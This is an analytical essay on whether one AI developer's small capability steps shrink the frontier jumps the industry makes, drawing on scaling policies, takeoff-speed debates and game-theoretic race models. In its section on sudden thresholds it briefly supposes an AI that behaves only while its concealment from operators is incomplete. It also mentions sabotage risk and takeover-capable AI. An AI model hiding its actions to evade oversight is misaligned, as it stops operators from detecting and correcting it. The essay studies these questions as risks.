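# Whether one AI developer's small capability steps limit the size of the steps the whole industry takes

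## The question and the terms it needs

AI companies release a succession of models, most of them more capable than the ones before. The jump in capability from one model to the next can be small or large, and the developer can partly choose its size. A company that fears people could misuse its models for cyberattacks or lose control of them may choose to advance in small steps and study each model before building a stronger one. It can't choose the size of its competitors' steps. The question is whether one company's small steps shrink the largest jump that society has to adapt to, or whether another company makes that jump instead.

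Suppose every model has a score for overall capability on a single scale. (The research group Epoch AI publishes such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests.) Company A has the best model, at 100 points. Over a year it releases successors at 102, 104 and 106, and spends months testing each. Company B, whose last model scored 103, then releases one that scores 118. The public has to cope with a 12-point jump in the best available model, even though Company A never moved by more than two points at a time.

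### Steps, pace and three frontiers

The *frontier* is the capability of the best model that exists at a given time. It was 106 points before company B's release and 118 after. A developer's *own step* is the difference in capability between its new model and its previous best. Company A's own steps were two points each, and company B's was fifteen. A *frontier step* is the amount by which a new model raises the frontier. Company B's was twelve points. If its model had scored 105, the frontier step would have been zero, because a better model already existed.

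*Pace* is capability gained per unit of time. Twelve points a year is the same pace whether the points arrive one a month or all in December, but the single December step is twelve times as large as each monthly one. A company can also slow its pace without making its steps smaller, by delaying a model six months and then releasing it unchanged.

Much of the current debate is about pace. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses "pacing the frontier" to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AIs above a specified level of capability. Under a rule that controls only timing, developers could still reach the permitted level in one large step or several small ones.

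Slowing down can even make a later step larger by creating an *overhang*, which is unused computing power or know-how that would allow a sudden jump once someone used it. The AI Futures Project raises this problem for international agreements. Chips that companies are barred from using to improve their models pile up, and could allow a very fast advance if the agreement collapsed.

"The best model that exists" is also ambiguous, since companies use models internally before they sell them, and most of the strongest models are never available for download. The phrase could refer to any of three frontiers: the best model inside any company, the best one offered to the public, or the best one that anyone can download. Suppose that no company had a private model above 106 points until company B finished its new one, and that the best downloadable model scored 95. A third company, C, later publishes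 a model that scores 110.

| Event | Best inside any company | Best on public offer | Best downloadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| B finishes its 118-point model and uses it in-house | +12 | 0 | 0 |
| B sells access to it four months later | 0 | +12 | 0 |
| C lets anyone download its 110-point model | 0 | 0 | +15 |

Company C's model is an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) anyone can download and run. Company C cannot recall the downloaded copies. Paying customers would hardly notice the model, because a better one is already on sale. It matters much more to people who want a model without safeguards. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, judged that anyone holding a model's parameters could almost certainly undo its safety training for less than 1% of what the model cost to train.

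The inside frontier matters most for AI research itself, because a company can use its best model to develop the next one before outsiders know the current one exists. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. The company must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of runaway automated research.

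A *fast follower* is a developer that reaches the leader's level within months, partly by learning from what the leader has shown. One way to learn is *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### Why the size of a step matters

Developers count on carrying safety lessons from one model to the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes progress as a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI adds that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems and training paradigms". They are less likely to hold after a large step, because the tests and safeguards were developed for a much weaker model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a stronger model, then in limited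 internal use, that failed in ways the existing tests had not captured. Tests can also miss failures after a small step, so the argument depends on their missing more after a large one. That is plausible, but a single incident cannot establish it.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems generally smarter than humans. It said this would give people and governments time to see what was happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI wanted to avoid a situation with "one shot to get it right".

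This second argument conflates step size with pace. Ten small steps in one month would give a parliament no more time to respond than one large step. When OpenAI later said that it had come to expect "continuous" progress, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of very capable AI, asked what the word meant. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* also called the company's messaging about the expected pace confusing. The complaint is fair, since progress without any jumps can still be very fast.

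Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that developers used the time for alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend. He adds that the public needs time to deliberate. Small steps alone would not provide that extra time, but they would give developers more intermediate models to learn from.

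### How a developer can limit its own steps

The most explicit attempts date from 2023, when two companies tied safety tests to the computing power, or compute, used to train a model. Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can track it during training, but can find out what a model can do only by testing it.

In the first version of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute". This is roughly the compute a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a training run of the same size therefore counts double. The company also promised tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and from better tools.

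The aim was to limit overshoot, meaning how far a model could pass a danger point before anyone noticed. If the danger point is *T*, measured in effective compute, Anthropic wanted its tests to trip at *T*/6. In the worst case, a model passes a test just short of *T*/6 and trips the next one after a fourfold increase in effective compute, at almost two thirds of *T*. Effective compute can then grow by another factor of 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous, so training can continue while the evaluators finish their work. If the tests had been set to trip at *T*/3, with the same fourfold interval, the model could have ended up a third beyond *T*. If a test tripped and stronger safeguards were not ready, Anthropic was to pause training.

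OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a shorter interval: tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough.

Neither rule limited the size of the step. A developer whose next model uses sixteen times the effective compute of its last would reach two of Anthropic's checkpoints, or about four of OpenAI's. If the model passed them all, the public would still receive the sixteenfold increase in one step. OpenAI came closer to a cap in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where it suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grows. That proposal depends on several developers agreeing, so it doesn't help a company acting alone.

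Anthropic loosened these requirements in October 2024. It kept the fourfold interval, extended the three-month interval to six months, and dropped the sixfold buffer, explaining that the science of evaluation could not yet establish how large a buffer should be. Its current policy, in force since July 2026, centers on risk reports every three to six months.

A developer can also release a finished model in stages, to a few trusted users first or in weaker versions before the full one. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It now presents its initial refusal to release the model as outsized caution, suited to a world of sudden jumps. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who later led policy research at the company, objected that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each stage, as it recommends today. On either reading, staged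 release breaks up the step only on the public frontier, because the inside frontier has already moved by the time the release starts.

The newest device is the *waiting period*, a set time when a developer may not use a new model to improve later ones. It is a response to the growing share of AI research done by models, because the sooner developers use a new model for research, the sooner its successor arrives. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period in late 2026 and also delayed its next model, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). The AI Futures Project has floated a nine-month period that the US government would impose on every company. With a wait that long, the public would probably get each model before the developer's own researchers could use it, the reverse of the usual order.

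A waiting period first slows a developer's progress. It also makes steps smaller if the developer releases models on a fixed schedule, such as every six months, because each model will be weaker than it would have been. If the developer instead waits for a fixed improvement, it will release the same model later.

### Two answers

The main argument that one developer's restraint helps everyone comes from Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt published safety methods. Good practices also attract good staff. Amodei writes that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join, and that those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterward. He sees similar effects through customers and the press. But copying a smaller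 capability step would cost a rival more than copying a safety test, because the rival would have to sell a weaker model than it could have. Amodei also acknowledges that a company influences others more when it leads, but that its lead speeds up the field.

Restraint might also spread even if no one wants to imitate it. The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. The argument is about a whole country, but it should also apply to a single leading developer to the extent that its rivals learn from it.

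The opposing view is that one developer's restraint only changes which developer takes the large steps. Anthropic itself makes this argument to explain why it no longer promises to meet its strictest safety standards regardless of what competitors do. It says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, also says that society may need to buy time, but that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei signed it, so one person can evidently hold much of both views.

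The two answers differ on where a rival's next model comes from. If company B reached 118 points largely by studying company A's models, smaller steps by A would have left B with less to study, but if B got there with its own chips and ideas, smaller steps by A would have made no difference to it.

Several companies could be company B in late 2026. Amodei wrote in November that the gap between the leading US companies seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Many Chinese models are open-weight, so a Chinese developer that catches up can move the downloadable frontier even when it adds nothing to the other two frontiers.

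## How one developer's steps combine with others' into the industry's step

A frontier step is *x* − *F*, where *x* is the new model's score and *F* is the best score so far. If *x* is lower than *F*, the step is zero. The developer's own previous score does not appear in this rule.

The rule doesn't include the size of the leader's steps either. When a rival releases a stronger model, the resulting frontier step depends on the leader's level at that moment, regardless of whether the leader got there in ten small steps or one large one.

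### A worked example

Companies A and B both start with models that score 100. Company A gains two points a month and releases a new model at the end of each month. Company B releases nothing until the sixth month, when it releases a model that scores 112. By then A has made five releases, the latest of which scores 110. B's own step is twelve points, but its frontier step, the amount by which it raises the industry's best score, is two.

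If A gains one point a month instead, it stands at 105 and B's frontier step is seven. Without A, B's step is twelve. To vary A's step size without changing its pace, suppose A reaches 110 on the same day as before, but in a single release. B's frontier step is again two, but A has caused a ten-point step.

| What A does in the first five months | A's score when B releases | B's frontier step | Largest frontier step by anyone |
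|---|---|---|---|
| Five releases, two points each | 110 | 2 | 2 |
| One release of ten points | 110 | 2 | 10 |
| Five releases, one point each | 105 | 7 | 7 |
| Nothing | 100 | 12 | 12 |

In every row the frontier rises from 100 to 112, so the frontier steps always add up to 12. Company A affects only the size of those steps. They are smallest when A takes small steps at full pace. When A progresses more slowly, B advances the frontier by a larger step.

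Taking small steps makes it harder to keep up the pace, because every new model needs testing. If A stops all capabilities work for half a month after each model and builds a model with every month of work, it gains two points every month and a half, which is a third less than its full pace. If it puts six months of work into each model, it gains twelve points every six and a half months, only about 8% less than its full pace. So a precaution that applies to each model slows a developer more when its steps are small. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period should slow the company much less than a complete stop would, since it can go on using older models for research, but the slowdown also grows with the number of models.

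Company A must also be near the frontier. If it had started at 90, its five releases would have taken it to 100, and B would still have advanced the frontier by twelve.

Other developers can supply the intermediate steps too. Suppose A moves at half pace and company C releases a 108-point model in the fourth month, when A is at 103. C raises the frontier by five points and B later raises it by four, so the largest step is five points instead of seven. A's slowdown enlarges the largest step less when more developers are near the frontier and release at different times.

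### Spillover

So far B's progress has not depended on A's. But if B learns from A's papers, former staff or model outputs, it will slow down when A does. *Spillover* is the share of a leader's gain or loss of ground that passes on to its rivals. At half pace, A gives up five points by the time B releases. If the spillover is *s*, B loses 5*s* points and its model scores 112 − 5*s*. Company A stands at 105, so:

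B's frontier step = (112 − 5*s*) − 105 = 2 + 5(1 − *s*)

The step is seven points with no spillover, four if *s* is 0.6, and two if *s* is 1, which is the same as if A had never slowed down. More generally, if B would have led by *d* points with A at full pace, and A gives up *g* points, the step is *d* + *g*(1 − *s*).

The five points that A gives up lower the frontier by 5*s* points and increase B's step by the rest. At *s* = 0.6, the frontier is at 109 in the sixth month instead of 112, but the last step up to it is four points instead of two. A slowdown can therefore give society more time but also a bigger jump. This helps legislators who need time, but not engineers whose tests were developed for the previous model.

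A's slowdown would push the step below two points only if B's progress fell by more than A's did. Having less to copy is unlikely to slow B that much, so B would probably have to hold back by choice or because a law required it.

The formula assumes that B releases on a fixed date. If B waits until its model scores 112, spillover delays the model rather than weakening it, and A can use the extra time to improve its own. If A improves by one point a month, a two-month delay narrows the step from seven points to five, and a five-month delay narrows it to two. Experiments on copying a model from its outputs help to estimate *s*, but they cover only one of the ways progress passes between companies.

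### Does a slightly weaker model come first?

In the example, B's new model is twelve points above its last one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that big jumps like this should be rare at the frontier, partly for economic reasons. If someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", and profit from it in the meantime. With many developers looking for such opportunities, one of them builds the slightly worse system first.

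If Christiano is right, someone will release a model at 110 or 111 before B reaches 112, whatever A does. A would then have little effect on the size of the largest step, whether it slowed down or kept taking small steps.

The argument requires the weaker version to be both easier to build and nearly as valuable. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains the second condition by saying that slightly less cool versions of cool things are still pretty cool. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, disputed the argument's claims about both competition and value in a debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

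Yudkowsky answers the argument from competition by pointing to secrets, which the investor Peter Thiel describes as things that people could know but few yet do. He says Christiano's argument rules out anyone spending $1 billion on the crucial path to AGI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it, and he thinks the history of technology is full of such cases. The world spent heavily on machines for travel, but the Wright brothers' airplane came from a small project outside that main effort. Many companies were investing in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat a top professional at the board game Go, but no comparable team with corporate computing power was trying to build the same thing. Yudkowsky accepts that many competitors might be investing in the path to AGI, but he objects to treating that as the default.

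Christiano answered that jumps happen where few people have invested. In a follow-up discussion, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky (2021) went through the numbers for Go. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was about 3,200 points above a 2012 program. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, putting AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. After adjusting for faster hardware and flaws in the ratings, Christiano settled on a lead of about ten years, which he conceded was a lot bigger than the figure he had started with.

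He attributed the jump to how little effort anyone had previously spent on Go. He argued that as a technology becomes more important, it behaves less like an innovation and more like an industry, and big jumps become much rarer. He considered the jump made by nuclear weapons the largest that was plausible. Yudkowsky doubted that competition smooths progress so reliably. He pointed out that financial markets have far more participants than the AI industry and still react late and swing sharply.

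Investment in AI has since become enormous, and several leading companies now compete closely. This supports Christiano's view for widely known methods, but one developer could still find a secret method, since many competitors can all overlook the same thing. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a small team with very little computing power takes a system from "unimpressive" to far beyond human intelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months. The leader's restraint would then hardly matter. If B's secret method produced a model at 300 points, A's progress from 100 to 110 would only reduce the frontier step from 200 points to 190.

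A newcomer might also pass the leaders by improving faster than they do. The size of its frontier step would then depend on when it released its first model. Christiano bet that newcomers would start with something slightly worse than the best existing system, in which case their first frontier step would be zero and the next ones small. In general, he expected usefulness to rise smoothly, "with step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something".

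### Sudden thresholds

Yudkowsky's other main reply is that a slightly weaker system may be almost worthless. He compares AI that improves itself to a nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor. A pile's behavior depends on its multiplication factor, roughly the number of neutrons in one generation of the chain reaction for each neutron in the previous generation. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 if the factor is 0.999, but grow to about 22 billion if it is 1.001. Only the second pile sustains a chain reaction, though the two are nearly identical. Yudkowsky says that a slightly worse pile did exist before the first one that worked, but only an hour earlier.

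Incentives can have thresholds too. An AI that wants to act against its operators' wishes, and can hide 95% of what its actions mean, has good reason to behave because the operators would catch it. Once it is confident of hiding everything, that reason disappears, so a gain of five percentage points in concealment completely changes its behavior. Yudkowsky also cites chimpanzees, which by his estimate have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies design AI to be useful at every stage.

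Christiano expected the feedback from AI self-improvement to build up over months or years. At some point AI would double the speed of AI research. The next doubling might take another six months, and the one after that three. He argued that years before a system could improve itself explosively within a day, there must have been one that could do it within a month, and that earlier system would have set off the explosion. *Foom & Doom 1* objects that a smooth path requires some bottleneck that takes correspondingly long to remove. The dispute is therefore partly about what would slow the improvement, which the nuclear analogy can't settle.

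Continuous progress, which *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes from progress with real jumps, can still produce large frontier steps if it is fast. Each step is then roughly the pace of progress multiplied by the time since anyone last raised the frontier. If somebody releases a new best model every month, the steps are two points when the industry gains two points a month and twenty when it gains twenty. Christiano could be right that a slightly weaker system always comes first, but society could still face a large step if that system appeared only two hours earlier and nobody released it.

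### Does restraint store up a larger jump?

In the 2021 debate, Christiano said he would expect a sudden takeoff if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, and then one day became willing. By then they would have built up an overhang. Opponents of pauses argue more broadly that an overhang builds up while a developer holds back, because chips and research ideas keep improving.

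*Cruxes for overhang* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, identifies two conditions for a large step after a restriction on AI development. The restriction must end suddenly or developers must find a way around it, and they must then be able to recover most of the progress they missed. Suppose company A normally gains two points a month and stops for six months. If it catches up fully, it returns with a twelve-point step. If it only resumes its old pace, its next monthly step is two points and it stays twelve points below its old path. AI Impacts expects partial catch-up but doesn't know how much.

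Even if a developer catches up fully after a pause, it may not move the frontier by a large step, because rivals may already have made the same gains. In the following cases, Company B starts at 100 and releases a model every month, while Company A pauses for six months and then returns with all twelve points it missed.

| A's score before the pause | B's gain during the pause | Frontier just before A returns | A's new score | A's frontier step |
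|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 112 | 112 | 0 |
| 104 | 12 | 112 | 116 | 4 |
| 120 | 12 | 120 | 132 | 12 |
| 104 | 6 | 106 | 116 | 10 |

When B keeps up its pace, A's frontier step equals its original lead or the progress it stored up, whichever is smaller. If leading companies are only a few months apart, the frontier step of one that pauses alone can therefore be only a few months' progress. The last row is different because B depended on A, and B's progress halved when A stopped. That spillover kept the frontier at 106 instead of 112 during the pause, but it also left A to cover most of the stored progress in one step.

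Rivals also leave the store untouched if they can't get at it, for example because only A has the spare chips or knows the crucial method. A law that stops everyone also leaves it untouched, and the first developer to move when the law ends can take the whole jump. The overhang argument is therefore much stronger against an industry-wide pause that ends abruptly than against one company's restraint. Anthropic's worry about less careful rivals, which a commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* shares, still applies to a company that stops alone.

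There is little historical evidence for catch-up growth. An AI Impacts researcher searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause followed by a rapid return to the old trend, and found no good example (*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, 2023). The closest was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get those engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years without quite reaching the old trend.

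The researcher suggests that such cases are rare because governments seldom lift restrictions completely, investors and talented staff leave a restricted field, and manufacturers have less reason to improve its equipment after losing a major customer. These explanations fit a pause by a whole industry, but they apply much less to one AI company, because its rivals keep buying chips and training researchers. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* similarly argues that a general pause would slow hardware, research and investment together. Its author would be less surprised by a sharp jump if the pause held back only one of these. A company that stops alone is closer to that situation. It could catch up unusually fast, but its rivals can use the same chips in the meantime.

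A reader commenting on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* estimated that after a three-year pause, the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power, assuming three generations of chips, each four times as good as the last. But a developer can't turn all of that computing power into capability at once. AI Impacts notes that a very large training run goes better if the developer did one a tenth as large the year before. A developer that stops can also lose revenue, staff and useful data that would have helped it progress.

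In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano guessed at the size of this effect. He thought that speeding up AI by a day through better agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks) would slow it by about half a day later on, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days. If the effect works equally well in reverse, about half of any delay of this kind would last. But his guess was about the whole field, and agents were receiving little investment at the time. He thought the effect would be smaller, or even negative, where investment was already high.

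Catching up is easiest for a developer that has stopped only its releases because, as AI Impacts points out, it can keep learning from training new models. If A keeps gaining two points a month in-house but releases nothing for six months, it will have a twelve-point improvement that it can release in a day. Unless rivals have released something similar by then, the public gets all twelve points at once.

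### What a single score leaves out

A two-point step on a general scale can carry a model past an important threshold. Yudkowsky gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. He says the second version was good enough to start replacing other methods, while the first was not. Small steps limit how far past such a threshold a model can land, though they don't remove the threshold. This limit helps if the danger grows gradually beyond the threshold, but it helps much less if the first model to cross it can already hide everything it does from its operators.

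A general score can also hide a jump in one field. Suppose the best model scores 110 overall and B releases one that scores 108, so the frontier step is zero. But if B's model is far better than any other at breaking into computer systems, the people who defend those systems face a large step. Company A's small steps would have prepared them for it only if A's models had been improving at the same skill.

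The public score doesn't include models that companies keep to themselves. A participant in the discussion of *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* expects progress to look continuous inside AI companies and discontinuous outside them if capabilities accelerate but models are released no more often. For instance, a company that releases a model every six months might gain one point a month in the first half of a year and three points a month in the second. The public would see a step of six points and then one of eighteen, while the company's researchers would never see a gain of more than three points in a month.

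The same goes for the two-point step in the first example. Suppose B had finished its 112-point model early in the third month, when A's best model, in-house or public, scored 104. The inside frontier would have jumped by eight points that day. Company A's next three releases would have reduced the step the public saw to two points, but by then B could have been using the model for three months to build its successor.

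## Models of how rivals respond when one developer holds back

In the examples so far, company B followed a fixed plan, and only what it learned from company A could alter its progress. A real competitor might also notice that A had slowed down and change its plan in response. Economists and AI researchers have studied such reactions with formal models. They specify the players, their choices and their payoffs, and look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own.

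Players in these models mostly choose how careful to be, how hard to work or how fast to go, and almost never how large a step to take. The models therefore have only indirect implications for small steps, which apply when a developer loses speed by taking them, for instance because it has to test every AI system. If a developer took small steps without slowing down, its rivals in most of these models would have nothing to react to.

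### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

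A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the teams' *enmity*. At *e* = 0, teams don't care whose AI succeeds, and at *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, with a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader takes precautions only to the extent that its lead allows. For *µ* = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

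| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because a team that learns it is weak cuts its precautions to compete, and a leader does the same when it learns a rival is close behind. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is large. In that case only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

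Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a team that commits to full safety whatever the others do, but the outcome can be worked out from their model's rules. Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, both know all capabilities, and A leads B by 0.2. Normally A wins with a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If A commits to a safety level of 1, B can win with any level below 0.8 and has no reason to go much lower, so B wins and the risk falls to about 20%.

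The same commitment increases the risk if A is far ahead. With a lead of 0.6, A would have won at a risk of 40%, but if it holds back, B wins at a risk of about 60%. A third team can also undo the benefit, because two rivals may race each other even when the leader holds back, whereas a single close rival would ease off. If C is 0.1 behind B in the first case, B has to compete with C and chooses a safety level of only 0.1. The risk is then 90%, which is higher than if A had never held back.

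### When a follower gives up

Earlier economists who studied patent races asked when a follower would keep competing at all. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), showed that a tiny head start can be enough to drive a rival out. This happens if research would be profitable for one firm but not for two, and if the follower can never get ahead while the leader keeps working. The follower foresees that it would lose money by continuing and quits at once, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

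A follower stays in the race only if it has some hope of overtaking the leader, or *leapfrogging*. It could do this by making an early breakthrough in a project with several stages, or by making progress that the leader notices too late.

Fudenberg and colleagues model late detection with two firms that can each advance by zero, one or two units per period and see each other's progress one period late. Advancing by two units costs more than twice as much as advancing by one. If the firms are tied and not too far from the finish, both advance by two. A firm that is one unit behind sometimes advances by two and sometimes gives up, so the leader can't be sure which to expect. A firm two or more units behind gives up, and the leader continues at one unit per period.

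Suppose the prize is worth 90, advancing one unit costs 4 and advancing two costs 10. A is one unit from the finish and B is two. If B advances two units while A advances one, they tie, and B has a half chance of the prize, worth 45. In equilibrium, A advances two units with a probability of 7/9. B's expected gain from advancing two units is then 45 × 2/9 = 10, which equals the cost. B gives up about 87% of the time.

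If A had made a binding promise to advance by only one unit, B would sprint every time, paying 10 for something worth 45. The promise would even bring back a follower that had no chance before. If A is six units from the finish and B is eight, B would normally quit because A could speed up when chased. With the promise in place, A needs six periods, while B can finish in four at a cost of 40 and collect the 90.

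Of these models, this one comes closest to representing a choice of step size, and in it the rival speeds up. But every step takes one period, so a bigger step means a faster pace. The winner also takes the whole prize, whereas in reality a company with the second-best AI model can still sell it.

### Easy imitation and the leader's incentive

The model in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) has no single prize. Two firms in each industry sell competing products indefinitely, and each innovation cuts a firm's production costs by a fixed factor. Firms choose how much to spend on research, but not how large an innovation is. A follower must catch up with the leader, through its own research or by imitation, before it can try to get ahead.

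Imitation has two opposing effects. It discourages research, because a lead doesn't last as long. But it also brings firms level more often, and level firms usually do the most research, because getting ahead lets them escape tough competition. When firms are level, both are also trying to advance the best technology, whereas otherwise only the leader is. Aghion and colleagues find that a little imitation usually speeds up progress and that a lot always slows it.

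Their equations for very large innovations show both effects. When innovations are that large, a firm one step ahead has almost nothing more to gain, so the best technology advances only while the firms are level. Suppose a leader earns 1 a year, a follower earns nothing and level firms earn a third each. The interest rate is 3%, and innovating at an average rate of *x* times a year costs 5*x*². The ease of imitation, *h*, is the average number of times a year a follower would catch up without doing any research.

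| Ease of imitation (*h*) | Innovations a year by each level firm | Share of time the firms are level | Advances in the best technology per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 22% | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 43% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 71% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 89% | 1.1 |

How a follower would react to a leader's restraint depends on the size of innovations. When innovations are very small and the two products are not perfect substitutes, a follower three steps behind does about three times as much research as one a single step behind, because one success closes the whole gap. If the leader let its lead shrink, the follower would therefore do less research. When innovations are very large, the follower does more research after drawing level. Without imitation, its rate in the example rises from 0.19 to 0.34 innovations a year.

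Easy copying can also give a leader a commercial reason to hold back. In one version of their model, Aghion and colleagues assume that followers can copy only what the leader has put on the market. The leader may then shelve an innovation to keep its rival from learning how it works, but never one that is only a single step ahead of the rival. An AI company that did this would slow the public frontier while keeping its lead internally.

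### Restraint as cooperation

A rival might also hold back because it fears the same disaster. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats careful development as a collective action problem, in which companies would all prefer to be careful but each fears being careful alone. It names five conditions that make cooperation more likely: developers trust each other, gain a lot if all cooperate, lose little if they cooperate and others don't, gain little by exploiting a careful rival, and lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

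Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 10 if both are careful and 4 if both race. If only one is careful, it gets 1 and the other gets 8. Being careful is then the better choice for a company that thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to be careful too. If a company that was careful alone got 3 instead of 1, that threshold would fall to about 33%. A company presumably gives up less by taking small steps than by halting completely, so it risks less by trying them.

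If B believes A's commitment to be careful, it no longer has to guess what A will do. Being careful is then worth 10 to B and racing is worth 8, so B is careful too. But if racing against a careful rival were worth 12, B would race whatever A did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing even though both would prefer that neither did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view of the race to people who favor racing. It argues that they overestimate the prize and underestimate the risks, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race or pause, and also allows the costs of the race to exceed the benefits of winning it.

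Two recent models follow decisions about holding back over time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that develop at the same fixed speed until they stop for good. Development carries a growing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk disappears once both have stopped. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's improves.

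With the settings used for one of the paper's charts, there is an equilibrium in which both firms stop after about 3.5 units of development time. By the same formulas, if A stops at 1.0, B continues alone until about 2.3, and if A stops at 2.0, B continues until about 2.8. A's early stop gives B the lead, but the technology ends up less advanced than if A had continued, because B has less reason to take risks when its rival has stopped.

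B can respond this way only if it knows that A has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that if detection is slow enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stopped would lose ground while its rival, not knowing, kept going. Low trust has the same effect, since a firm gains little by stopping first if its rival may be the kind that never stops. Faster detection can backfire at moderate levels of trust, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

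*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again, which fits small steps better. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, slower than a firm's top speed. There is danger once the more advanced of the two firms' technologies gets ahead of safety knowledge, and the danger never falls as the gap widens. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, keeping pace with safety knowledge is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not. In between, either can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

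In one example from the middle range, A has a small lead and slows to half its top speed, and B races until it draws level. If B then slows down too, A's payoff is 0.370 relative to its initial profits. If both firms race after drawing level, A gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would have earned by racing from the start. Slowing down therefore lowers A's payoff by about 1.5% if B keeps racing and raises it by about 7% if B also slows down. B races while it is behind in both cases, so A can't tell from B's initial response whether B will slow down later.

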